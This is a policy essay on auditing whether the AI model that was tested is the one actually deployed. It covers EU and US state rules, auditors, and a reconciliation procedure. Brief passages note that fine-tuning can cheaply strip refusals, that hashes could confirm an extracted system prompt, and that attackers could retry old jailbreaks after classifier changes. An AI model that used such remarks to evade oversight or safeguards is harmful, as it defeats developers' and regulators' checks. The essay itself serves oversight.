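The Commission chose this test partly because it expects a modification on this scale to change the model noticeably and to involve a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright rules. It also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk, so the company making the modification should take responsibility.

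The threshold is relative because a fixed one would cover small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so fine-tuning a model ten times as large on the same data takes about ten times the compute.

A company can estimate compute before it starts work, without running any evaluations, which suits the many small firms that adapt existing models. But compute only loosely tracks how much the work changes the model, and the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

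The one-third compute threshold fails most clearly on safeguards. Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it to stop refusing dangerous requests might need very little compute. Even 10²¹ FLOP would be one part in 60,000 of the original training compute in the example, though the change could matter more for safety than months of extra training on legal documents. The Commission's argument about foresight implies that the original provider should foresee small modifications and allow for them in its own risk assessment. That is a heavy burden for providers of downloadable weights, and the guidelines do not spell it out.

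Changes outside the weights, such as new tools, a different harness or a much larger reasoning budget, use no training compute, so they would score zero on the test. Changing the harness alone sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's puzzle score.

Several companies could also modify a model in turn. Suppose one company spends 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP modifying the example model, and a second company starts from the modified version. If that version counts as the original, its training compute is 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the second company's threshold rises to about 2.6 × 10²⁵. Together, the two companies could add 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three-quarters of the original training compute, without either becoming a provider.

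The Commission could still act when a change falls below the one-third threshold, because the threshold only indicates whether a change is significant. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's abilities or risks. But companies may read the threshold as a firm rule, because the Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they pass one-third. A modifier that relied on the FAQ would have some reason to feel misled if the Commission pursued it for a smaller change.

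The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, which it calls primarily forward-looking. In practice, almost all responsibility for a GPAI model stays with its original developer, so the effect of the rules depends on what that developer must do after each update.

### The same model still needs assessment

Under the guidelines, a developer must keep the technical documentation up to date throughout the model's life, even if an update does not create a new model. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

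An update can move a model into the stricter systemic-risk class. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further training. It is still the same model, but its total is now 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If another company did the extra training, the added compute would be below one third of the original training compute (3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). On a literal reading, nobody would have a clear duty to notify, even though the model had received the same training.

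The guidelines do not specify which updates require which tests. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to demonstrate compliance, gives more detail. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in other ways and may face more requests for information, including about how they have modified their models.

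The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points they define in advance. A trigger can be an amount of training compute, but also a date, a stage of development, wider user access, more computing power for each answer, or new affordances (the tools and permissions a model has). A developer could define a trigger that would catch the harness change that raised Astra's score.

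Before launch, a signatory also carries out a full risk assessment and sends the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, a serious incident, and evidence that the earlier evaluations were inaccurate. If the cause is a deliberate change by the developer, the new assessment and updated report must be finished before the change is released. The update includes a changelog with a version number and date, a basic form of status accounting.

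If GPT-5.4 Pro is GPT-5.4 Thinking running several attempts in parallel, the two are the same model in EU law. A signatory that offered such a version would still have to consider whether the extra computing power undermined its earlier safety case, and could not rely on the shared weights alone.

For its most capable models, a signatory also updates the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable replacement will arrive within a month, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. For this last exemption, the reference model must normally have been through a full assessment, which should stop signatories from approving a long chain of models by comparing each with the last. The signatory must also know the reference model well, foresee no materially different risk scenarios for the new model, find that the new model scores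 at most negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

Like other claims of "no difference", the benchmark condition is easier to meet with small or easy tests, so an auditor would want the margin and the number of questions fixed beforehand. The developer also initially decides what counts as "materially", much as Anthropic does with "significantly more capable" in its policy. But a signatory has to defend that judgement to a regulator, which Anthropic's policy does not require.

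### One update under both sets of rules

Suppose the developer of Heron 2, the invented model from the sample manifest, fine-tunes it for two more weeks and points the name "heron-2" at the new version. The new version counts as the same model for the developer, who updates the documentation and, if the risks have changed materially, the Model Report.

A vendor's recruitment tool also calls "heron-2" and now ranks some applicants differently, though the vendor has changed nothing. From December 2027, the vendor may have a substantially modified system on the market if the tool's accuracy or fairness has changed and the initial conformity assessment did not cover such a change.

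The vendor can avoid this by calling a dated snapshot that never changes, but only some of the developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied offer one. The Act requires suppliers to providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide, but CERRE notes that it contains little on how companies should notify one another of modifications. A careful vendor would therefore require advance notice of every new snapshot in that agreement, and run its own accuracy and fairness tests before switching.

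## Who could require or carry out such an audit?

A recruitment vendor's contract can require the developer to give notice of every new snapshot, but the vendor can't inspect the developer's servers. To compare the tested and deployed configurations, an auditor needs the evaluation records, a record of what the servers loaded, and enough authority to get both. Several bodies meet some of these requirements.

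| Candidate | Access now | What it can demand | Does its job include checking the deployed model's identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's internal auditors | Potentially everything | Whatever management allows | Only if management includes it |
| METR, Apollo Research and similar groups | Pre-release versions, usually for days or weeks | Nothing beyond their agreement with the developer | No |
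| UK and US government institutes | Much the same, sometimes with safeguards off | Nothing beyond their agreement | No |
| Independent auditors under Illinois law | None until 2028 | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Indirectly, through the developer's own promises |
| Verification organisations under California law | None yet | Nothing, since hiring them is voluntary | Only if the client asks |
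| European Commission | Documents it requests | Documents, access to the model, corrective measures | Not expressly, but it could ask |

### Internal audit teams

Internal auditors could do a physical configuration audit immediately, because they can hash the files on the company's servers without negotiating for access. Their weakness is that they report to people who want to release the model.

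The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories whose models have systemic risk to divide responsibility for that risk into four parts: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets these duties and offers a checklist. Comparing tested and deployed models would fit best under assurance, but a company could fill that role without making the comparison.

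An internal auditor whose findings management ignores has some legal protection. California and Illinois forbid developers of the largest models to retaliate against certain employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the state's AI safety law. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an auditor who only keeps release records might not qualify.

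### Outside evaluators and government institutes

METR and Apollo Research test models by agreement, so the developer decides which checkpoint they see, when and for how long. The longest access to a recent model documented in miclchen's list is METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before launch. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. The agreements cover testing before release, and the groups have no general right to check afterwards what the servers are running.

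Some outside testers also have a stake in the result. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5, and miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies, but they too get access by agreement. CAISI had about a week each with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill, so AISI seems unlikely to get statutory powers soon.

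### The promises of September 2026

Voluntary commitments by two AI companies could bring outsiders closer to the servers that run their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

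Embedded evaluators would be well placed to compare configurations because they could hash the tested and served files themselves. They would need permission to read deployment records as well as to test models. They would also need the right to publish a mismatch, since without it they would be in much the same position as internal auditors.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according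 to Gizmodo. An auditor under the accord could examine a company's controls thoroughly without looking at a weight file, so the accord's usefulness for configuration audits depends on the terms of each engagement.

### State laws that require reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Before or when such a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require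 a snapshot name or a hash.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified" either. A large developer has to describe in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The company that makes a change therefore also classifies it, as a defense contractor does with a Class II change. Because the law defines a frontier model by its training, an edit to the system prompt, like the one that altered Grok in May 2025, probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

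The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful here. A company that presented an earlier checkpoint's results as those of the released model could be breaking it. But the ban doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith, and a single sentence about a "near-final" model, like the one in OpenAI's o1 card, might be enough to avoid liability. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

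New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the Act's definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical to those in California and Illinois, apart from the Illinois audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) also groups the New York and California laws as assessment and disclosure regimes. Neither New York nor California requires developers to let an outsider verify what they disclose.

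### California's voluntary verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California added two laws about auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. A verifier can accept market rates from that company, but not payment that depends on the result.

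SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Early drafts gave developers a strong incentive to hire one, since a developer sued for harm would have had a defence if its model was certified or, in a later draft, a presumption of reasonable care. Under the enacted version, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a case.

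Legislators also changed the definition of a covered audit. One draft defined it as a check on whether a model or system meets minimum requirements for safety, reliability and so on. The final text refers to "internal controls, processes, or systems", so an auditor can satisfy it by examining how a company manages its releases, without determining what any particular release contains. The agency could still narrow this gap, because it must consider whether a verifier can assess the risks of a model or system "in operation".

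### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Governor Pritzker signed the law in July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party for an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

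The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without copying or removing anything. These restrictions suit weight files, because an auditor can hash a file there and leave with only the 64-character value.

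The audit measures compliance with the part of the law that covers safety frameworks and transparency reports. The law does not require a check that the deployed model is the one tested, but an auditor could still end up making one. Suppose the developer of the fictional model Heron 2 promises in its framework to run its biological tests on every release candidate. The law requires the developer to comply with its framework, so the auditor has good reason to ask for the manifests of the tested and served files. If the framework promises only to "assess models before deployment", the developer can point to a test of an earlier checkpoint, and the auditor has much less basis to object. This gives developers some reason to keep their frameworks vague.

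The risk summaries in a transparency report must cover assessments of the model that the developer is deploying, which gives the auditor a second argument for asking. Illinois, unlike California, calls for these summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A developer could add the root hash of the evaluated files to the machine-readable summary with very little work.

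One provision comes close to configuration control, but it covers only "unreleased model weights". Developers must describe how they protect these from unauthorised modification. It is unclear whether that term includes the weights of a model like Claude, which the public can use but not download.

The more serious limit is how often audits happen. If a developer updates a model every two weeks, about 26 versions pass between annual audits. The auditor can inspect the version in service on the day of the audit and sample the records of the others, so most of the assurance would come from the company's change control. Defense buyers make the same compromise when they validate a contractor's process instead of inspecting each unit.

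Within 30 days of getting the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are 0.2% and 0.6% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer, and bad publicity would probably cost the developer more.

The law's future depends partly on federal action. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own only if that rule requires equivalent third-party audits. The voluntary accord would be very unlikely to qualify. MultiState reports that OpenAI endorses the shared state framework as a de facto national standard, but a federal law could still override that framework.

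### The European Commission

The Commission has stronger powers over GPAI models than any American state. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model, use independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to take corrective measures, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

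Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Grounds for a fine include supplying incorrect information and refusing access for an evaluation.

These powers don't mention configuration audits, but they could support them. The Commission could ask for the as-tested and as-deployed manifests, and a provider that fabricated the as-deployed one would risk a fine. If the Commission doubted the answer, it could seek access to the model to check, though access through an ordinary API would not be enough.

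The Illinois audit happens every year, but the Commission has to decide to use these powers, and it also needs to learn that something is wrong. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. The draft regulation concerns AI systems, not GPAI models, but a hosting company that reported a developer's undisclosed change would need the same protection.

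### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of private auditors with deep access to confidential information. They would verify developers' safety and security claims and judge developers' practices against each developer's own policies, the law and industry standards. The audits would cover the whole company, including models used only internally, because a sound test of one model can miss a failure elsewhere in the company.

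Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and at the lower levels auditors depend heavily on what the company provides. For configuration, this presumably means accepting the developer's word that the tested checkpoint is the released one. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more non-public information and less reliance on company statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. Having auditors check a manifest with their own tools seems a more modest step, and parts of it are already possible.

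To protect their independence, auditors would disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to having the audited company pay. The Illinois law forbids tying an auditor's pay to the result, but the developer can still choose a different auditor the next year, which puts subtler pressure on the current one.

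To protect confidentiality, they suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site under strict non-disclosure agreements, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider may see. A summary is much less reliable than a hash for checking whether two files are identical.

Few organisations know AI evaluation, information security and corporate governance equally well, so the proposal allows subcontracting and joint teams. It also calls for an accreditation programme and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Several contributors have an interest in demand for audits because they work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could carry them out. Contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

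The most relevant recommendation here is that audit findings should expire. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and software would continuously monitor for configuration drift. For example, if an audit of Heron 2 listed the hashes of the model's weights, system prompt and classifiers, a new system prompt would suspend the finding that day, and no one would have to judge whether the edit was substantial.

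### The missing buyer

In a defense audit, the buyer takes part and can refuse to accept the item before paying, when it has the most leverage over the contractor. A customer of a hosted model has no delivery to refuse, and the developer can replace the model a week later without changing its name. The Illinois auditor reports up to a year later and can't stop a release. The Commission can seek a recall, the closest equivalent to refusing delivery, but by then people are already using the model.

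Governments could recover some of this power as buyers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that they include auditing requirements in their purchasing, with stricter ones for health and defense. A ministry could specify a dated snapshot, demand matching manifests before it pays, and refuse to move to a new version until its own staff had resolved the differences. The audit would cover only the ministry's configuration, and a developer with millions of other customers could decline the contract more easily than a missile maker could. But American federal agencies have an unusual advantage in California, whose law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and the federal government.

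## What would a comparison of the tested and the deployed model require from a frontier developer?

A developer would need to record the configurations it tested and the ones it runs, then explain every difference between them, much as accountants reconcile a firm's books with its bank statements. No law yet clearly requires this comparison, but a developer could start doing it voluntarily now.

### The procedure

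1. Before each evaluation, freeze the configuration and save its manifest. The test software writes the manifest's hash into every result.
2. At release, build a manifest for each configuration on offer from what the servers have loaded, not from the release plan.
3. Have a program compare the manifests item by item and list the differences.
4. Resolve each difference by matching identity, new evidence, correction or an approved deviation.
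5. Have a named person sign the result.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 after every controlled change.
7. Repeat them at intervals on live servers, even if nobody has reported a change.

Freezing means that nobody changes a listed item until the test ends. If an item has to change, the evaluators save a new manifest and note the first result it applies to. One release may have half a dozen as-tested manifests, because testing takes weeks and training often continues during that time. Some will differ from the product on purpose, as when testers switch off the classifiers. The program should still list that difference, and the developer resolves it by running a second test with the classifiers on.

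A developer can resolve an apparent difference between the tested and deployed model in four ways. It can establish identity by showing that two names refer to the same thing, for instance when the evaluators logged a release candidate under a working title and its hash equals that of the served file. It can produce new evidence by testing the deployed configuration, or by showing that the old result carries over within a margin fixed beforehand. It can make a correction by changing the deployed system back to what the evaluators tested, or by fixing a wrong record. Finally, it can accept the difference for a limited time or number of users as an approved deviation, which needs a reason, an approver and an expiry date.

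The wording of the signed statement matters, because none of the Pentagon's certification sheets includes a statement that the tested and delivered articles share a configuration. A developer's statement could read: "We have resolved every difference between the configurations used for the published results and the configurations now in service, except the open deviations listed below." The signer needs the authority to stop the release and should not be the engineer who deployed the model.

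Step 7 has to reach every server. In July 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, began installing new order-routing code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that no second technician reviewed the work and that no written procedure required it. On 1 August, orders arrived with a setting that activated the new code on seven servers but, on the eighth, activated code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

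The stale server apparently did no harm until somebody used the setting, so testing its behaviour before then would probably have found nothing. A comparison of files would have found the old code at once, provided it covered that server. A spot check of two servers chosen at random would have missed the stale one three times in four.

### One release, eight differences

The example below follows the release of Heron 2, the fictional model from the sample manifest. Its developer plans to launch it on 1 October 2026.

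| Difference | As tested | As deployed | Resolution | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Red team attacked heron-2-0904 | heron-2-0918 | New evidence: of 3,100 harmful requests to each, 62 and 65 succeeded | Margin of one point, set beforehand; both result files |
| Lower precision | 16-bit weights | FP8 weights | Identity: repeating the conversion gives the same hash. New evidence: automated tests on the FP8 file | Conversion record, results |
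| New system prompt | Revision 12 | Revision 13, which asks for shorter answers | Correction: coding scores fell, so the developer restored revision 12 | Both scores, date restored |
| Classifier update | Cyber version 8 | Cyber version 9, retrained overnight against a new jailbreak | Deviation for 14 days, until the developer has rerun the old attacks | Reason, approver, expiry on 15 October |
| Longer reasoning budget | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens for paying users | Correction: hacking tasks solved rose from 18 to 31 of 60, above the alert level of 30, so the tier launches at 32,000 | Both results, decision |
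| Second cloud host | Own servers, compiler 6.2 | Partner's servers, compiler 6.1 | Identity for the weights; correction for the compiler | Host's signed manifest, date of fix |
| A/B test | heron-2-0918 | heron-2-0929 for 2% of users | Deviation for seven days, after automated tests for severe risks | Separate manifest, end date |
| Internal-only variant | Classifiers on, no network access | Staff version with classifiers off and network access | New evidence: tests for sabotage and out-of-scope actions | Its own baseline, outside the public claims |

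The first row passes because the 95% interval for the rise in successful attacks ends at about 0.8 points, below the margin. That result covers how often the model gives harmful answers but not its knowledge, so if the outside testers had measured its skill in biology, the developer would have to repeat a skill test on the newer checkpoint.

The developer should make the corrections before rerunning the attacks, so that one run covers the final checkpoint at the final precision with the final prompt and classifiers. If it reran the attacks while revision 13 was loaded and then restored revision 12, the new results would apply to a configuration that never shipped.

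A cloud host can keep serving a model for months after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. Amazon also served one of Cohere's models for about eleven months after Cohere had retired it. A developer therefore has to keep a model's records open after it switches off its own copy, and its contract with the host has to require a signed manifest for as long as the host serves the model.

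An internal variant can escape a developer's tests, and it can also mislead the developer about how the public version behaves. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why users' complaints about its coding product in the spring of 2026 were hard to reproduce. Many staff used a build for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the problems harder to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the worst fault in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build.

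### Which configuration answered a request?

Suppose a user complains on 20 October about a dangerous answer that Heron 2 gave at 14:12 on 3 October. To find out what produced that answer, an investigator needs six linked records.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Configuration register | Every approved manifest, under its own number |
| Deployment log | Which server loaded which configuration, from when to when, as read from the server |
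| Request log | Time, configuration number, A/B group, and whether the router used the fallback model |
| Change records | Who changed what, when and why, who approved it, and the evidence required |
| Deviation register | Scope, reason, approver and expiry of each deviation |
| Evaluation index | Every test result, with the hash of the manifest it came from |

The request log gives a configuration number and shows that the user was in the A/B test. The register lists the model as heron-2-0929. The deviation register shows that 2% of users had this model for a week, and the evaluation index shows that it had passed only the automated tests for severe risks. Within minutes, the investigator learns that the answer came from a version that had not been fully evaluated.

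Without the request log, the investigator could only tell that the answer came from one of the configurations live at 14:12. Adding a 16-byte configuration number to each of a billion requests a day would take 16 GB, or about 6 TB a year, and the developer wouldn't have to keep the conversations. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose works this way. Their prototype can store hashes of requests and answers in place of the text, so a user who saved an exact copy of an answer could show that it matches the entry. Their format could also require an approval on file before anyone logs a completed deployment, which would expose a release that skipped approval.

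The Claude Code complaints show how quickly the result of such a comparison can change. Anthropic traced them to three changes, none of them to the model's weights. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn until 10 April. From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. For a user of Claude Opus 4.6 with the default settings, the sequence was:

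| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Reasoning bug | Length limit in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | High | No | No |
| 16–19 April | High | No | Yes |

Counting only these three items, there were five configurations in under seven weeks. Version 2.1.101 fixed the bug, so people who had not updated presumably kept the bug for longer, and the record would need to include the version installed on the user's machine. The API was unaffected, so an outsider monitoring Opus 4.6 through it would have seen no change while users of the coding product complained.

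### What developers and banks already record

AI companies publish little about their internal change control. Anthropic announced the most specific measures after these faults. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a period of limited use and then a gradual release. These measures are close to change control for one configuration item in one product. The announcement doesn't mention a record that links each live configuration to its test results.

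Companies that build applications on these models can buy tools that do some of the record-keeping. Quessadda-Vial compared five commercial tools, including LangSmith and Langfuse, and found that all of them track prompt versions and trace what an application does at run time, but none includes an unchangeable baseline of the whole configuration as a standard feature. Quessadda-Vial was arguing for a new scheme to fill this gap, but the finding is consistent with Ojewale and colleagues' report that in many current deployments the information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

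Finance has gone further, because banks and brokers have relied on models for decades. The closest match is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) on algorithmic trading, which the UK kept after it left the EU. For every material change to its trading software, a firm must be able to establish what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. Every year the firm must validate its systems and write a report, which its internal auditors, if it has any, must check.

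A log of approved changes would not have caught Knight's error, because it would have listed the new code on all eight servers. The trading rules partly address this sort of error by also requiring firms to reconcile their own electronic logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and other partners. An AI developer could do the same with its cloud hosts by comparing its list of deployed configurations with what each host reports having loaded.

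Rules on banks' other models are looser. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 American guidance in April. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and describes keeping an inventory of models, validating them before first use and monitoring them afterwards. It is not enforceable and excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The accountancy firm KPMG reports that regulators plan to ask for information about such models.

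*Model risk management principles for banks*, from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), expects a bank to record how important and complex each model is, and to have that rating independently reassessed when it revalidates the model. For models that recalibrate themselves, the PRA expects banks to assess the sum of the changes over a long enough period, according to KPMG (2023). An AI developer that compared each update only with the previous one would not meet such an expectation.

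### Who would see the records

Most of the useful information could be public without revealing how the model works.

| Audience | Records |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Snapshot names and dates for each published result and each service; the number, type and resolution of the differences; open deviations in outline |
| Auditors and regulators | Full manifests, conversion records, classifier thresholds, routing rules, test transcripts, the request log for a disputed answer |
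| Nobody outside the company | Copies of the weights, users' conversations without a legal basis |

Developers publish far less than this today. Of the nine that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated, and it does so only in part. None names the snapshot behind its chatbot. Two offer a machine-readable changelog, and only Mistral includes chatbot changes in its developer changelog. A reader of Heron 2's public record would learn that a classifier was newer than the one used in the tests and that the developer had until 15 October to finish testing it, but would not learn the threshold.

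Trade secrets are the usual reason for publishing less. A developer can publish hashes to show that two files match, and auditors can read the unpublished material on the company's premises. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement between companies, in which each publishes a signed reference to an entry in its private log and a few harmless fields, such as a version name. An auditor can later check that the entry exists and that nobody has altered it.

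Hashes protect short secrets less well. If a classifier's blocking threshold is a number between 0.00 and 1.00 with two decimals, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which result matches. Someone who has extracted a suspected system prompt could also use a published hash to confirm it. The developer can prevent both by adding a long random value to each item before hashing it and disclosing that value only to auditors. The hash would still reveal when the item changed, so an attacker would know when to try old jailbreaks again. Publishing one combined hash for the whole configuration each week would hide most of this information.

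The full manifest is a more serious security problem. For Heron 2, it names the fallback model, the blocking thresholds, the list of blocked sites and the exact software versions, some of which may have known weaknesses. Anyone who stole it would know where to attack. The developer's deployment systems must already contain nearly all of this, since the servers could not run without it, but collecting it in one place and showing it to more people adds danger. The developer can split the register so that few people see the security settings, and record each time someone opens it, as Ojewale and colleagues propose for exports from their log. Some risk would remain, but it seems acceptable as long as the weights never leave the developer's premises.

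### What it would cost

No developer has published how much work a reconciliation takes, so any estimate rests on assumptions. Suppose a company makes four major releases a year with 20 differences each and 26 minor updates with three each, for a total of 158 differences. If each difference takes eight hours of staff time for a major release and two for a minor update, the total is about 800 hours a year, roughly half of one full-time job. Building the software might take three engineers six months.

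Gathering new evidence would cost more than keeping records. If one difference in ten takes five specialists a week, that is 80 person-weeks a year, about four times the record-keeping work. Automated tests might add computing costs of several hundred thousand dollars or more a year at customer prices. These figures are guesses, and a company with dozens of products would need several times as much. But it seems unfair to count all the testing as a cost of reconciliation, because a developer that makes a safety claim about the released model needs evidence about that model anyway.

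Developers worry more about lost time than about salaries. Items that match need no attention, so checking a minor update that changes only the system prompt might take an afternoon. But a company that wants to keep training until the last week before a major release would have to stop earlier, postpone the launch, or publish its unresolved deviations at launch. Publishing them keeps pressure on the company to resolve them without forbidding the launch, and bank supervisors accept something similar. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a model before validating it. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limits and consider controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring.

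The danger is that urgency becomes a routine reason for deviations. A developer that has ten open deviations at every launch probably has a deeper problem, as with repeated deviation requests in defense. Readers could notice this only if the developer published the number of open deviations.

### Several configurations at once

A critic could object that there is no single "deployed model". If Heron 2 comes in three tiers, on two hosts, with two chip types, two A/B groups and four effort settings, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 96 possible configurations, and no developer will run every evaluation on all of them.

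A developer doesn't have to check all 96 configurations separately, because they combine only 13 different values (3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 4). It can approve each value once and record which combinations are deployed. It then runs the full evaluations on the combinations most likely to cause harm, such as the highest effort setting in the tier with the weakest safeguards, and shorter tests on a sample of the rest. This approach can fail when items interact, as effort and harness did in GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores. The developer has to look for such interactions among the items it expects to matter most, and it will sometimes choose the wrong items.

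Having many configurations is also a reason to keep better records. According to Anthropic, each of the three changes to Claude Code affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, and early reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. If each complaint had included a configuration number, engineers could have sorted the complaints by configuration and probably noticed sooner that one group came from idle sessions and another from the new default.

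### Paperwork without safety

The objection with the best evidence is that a company can complete all the required paperwork and still run the wrong system. Knight was subject to a rule that required written controls, regular reviews and an annual certificate from the chief executive. The SEC found the 2012 certificate defective because it did not certify that the firm's controls complied with the rule. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's software sent staff 97 automated emails that reported a problem and named the old code, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

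Developers can guard against this by having a server stop taking requests when its files differ from the approved manifest, until someone resolves the difference. An error in the manifest itself could then shut down the whole service, so the rule might withdraw single servers automatically and call an engineer when more than a few fail together. An auditor can also test the process by arranging for one live server to run an outdated system prompt and timing how long the company takes to find it. This test costs very little and gives better evidence than signed forms of whether the process works.

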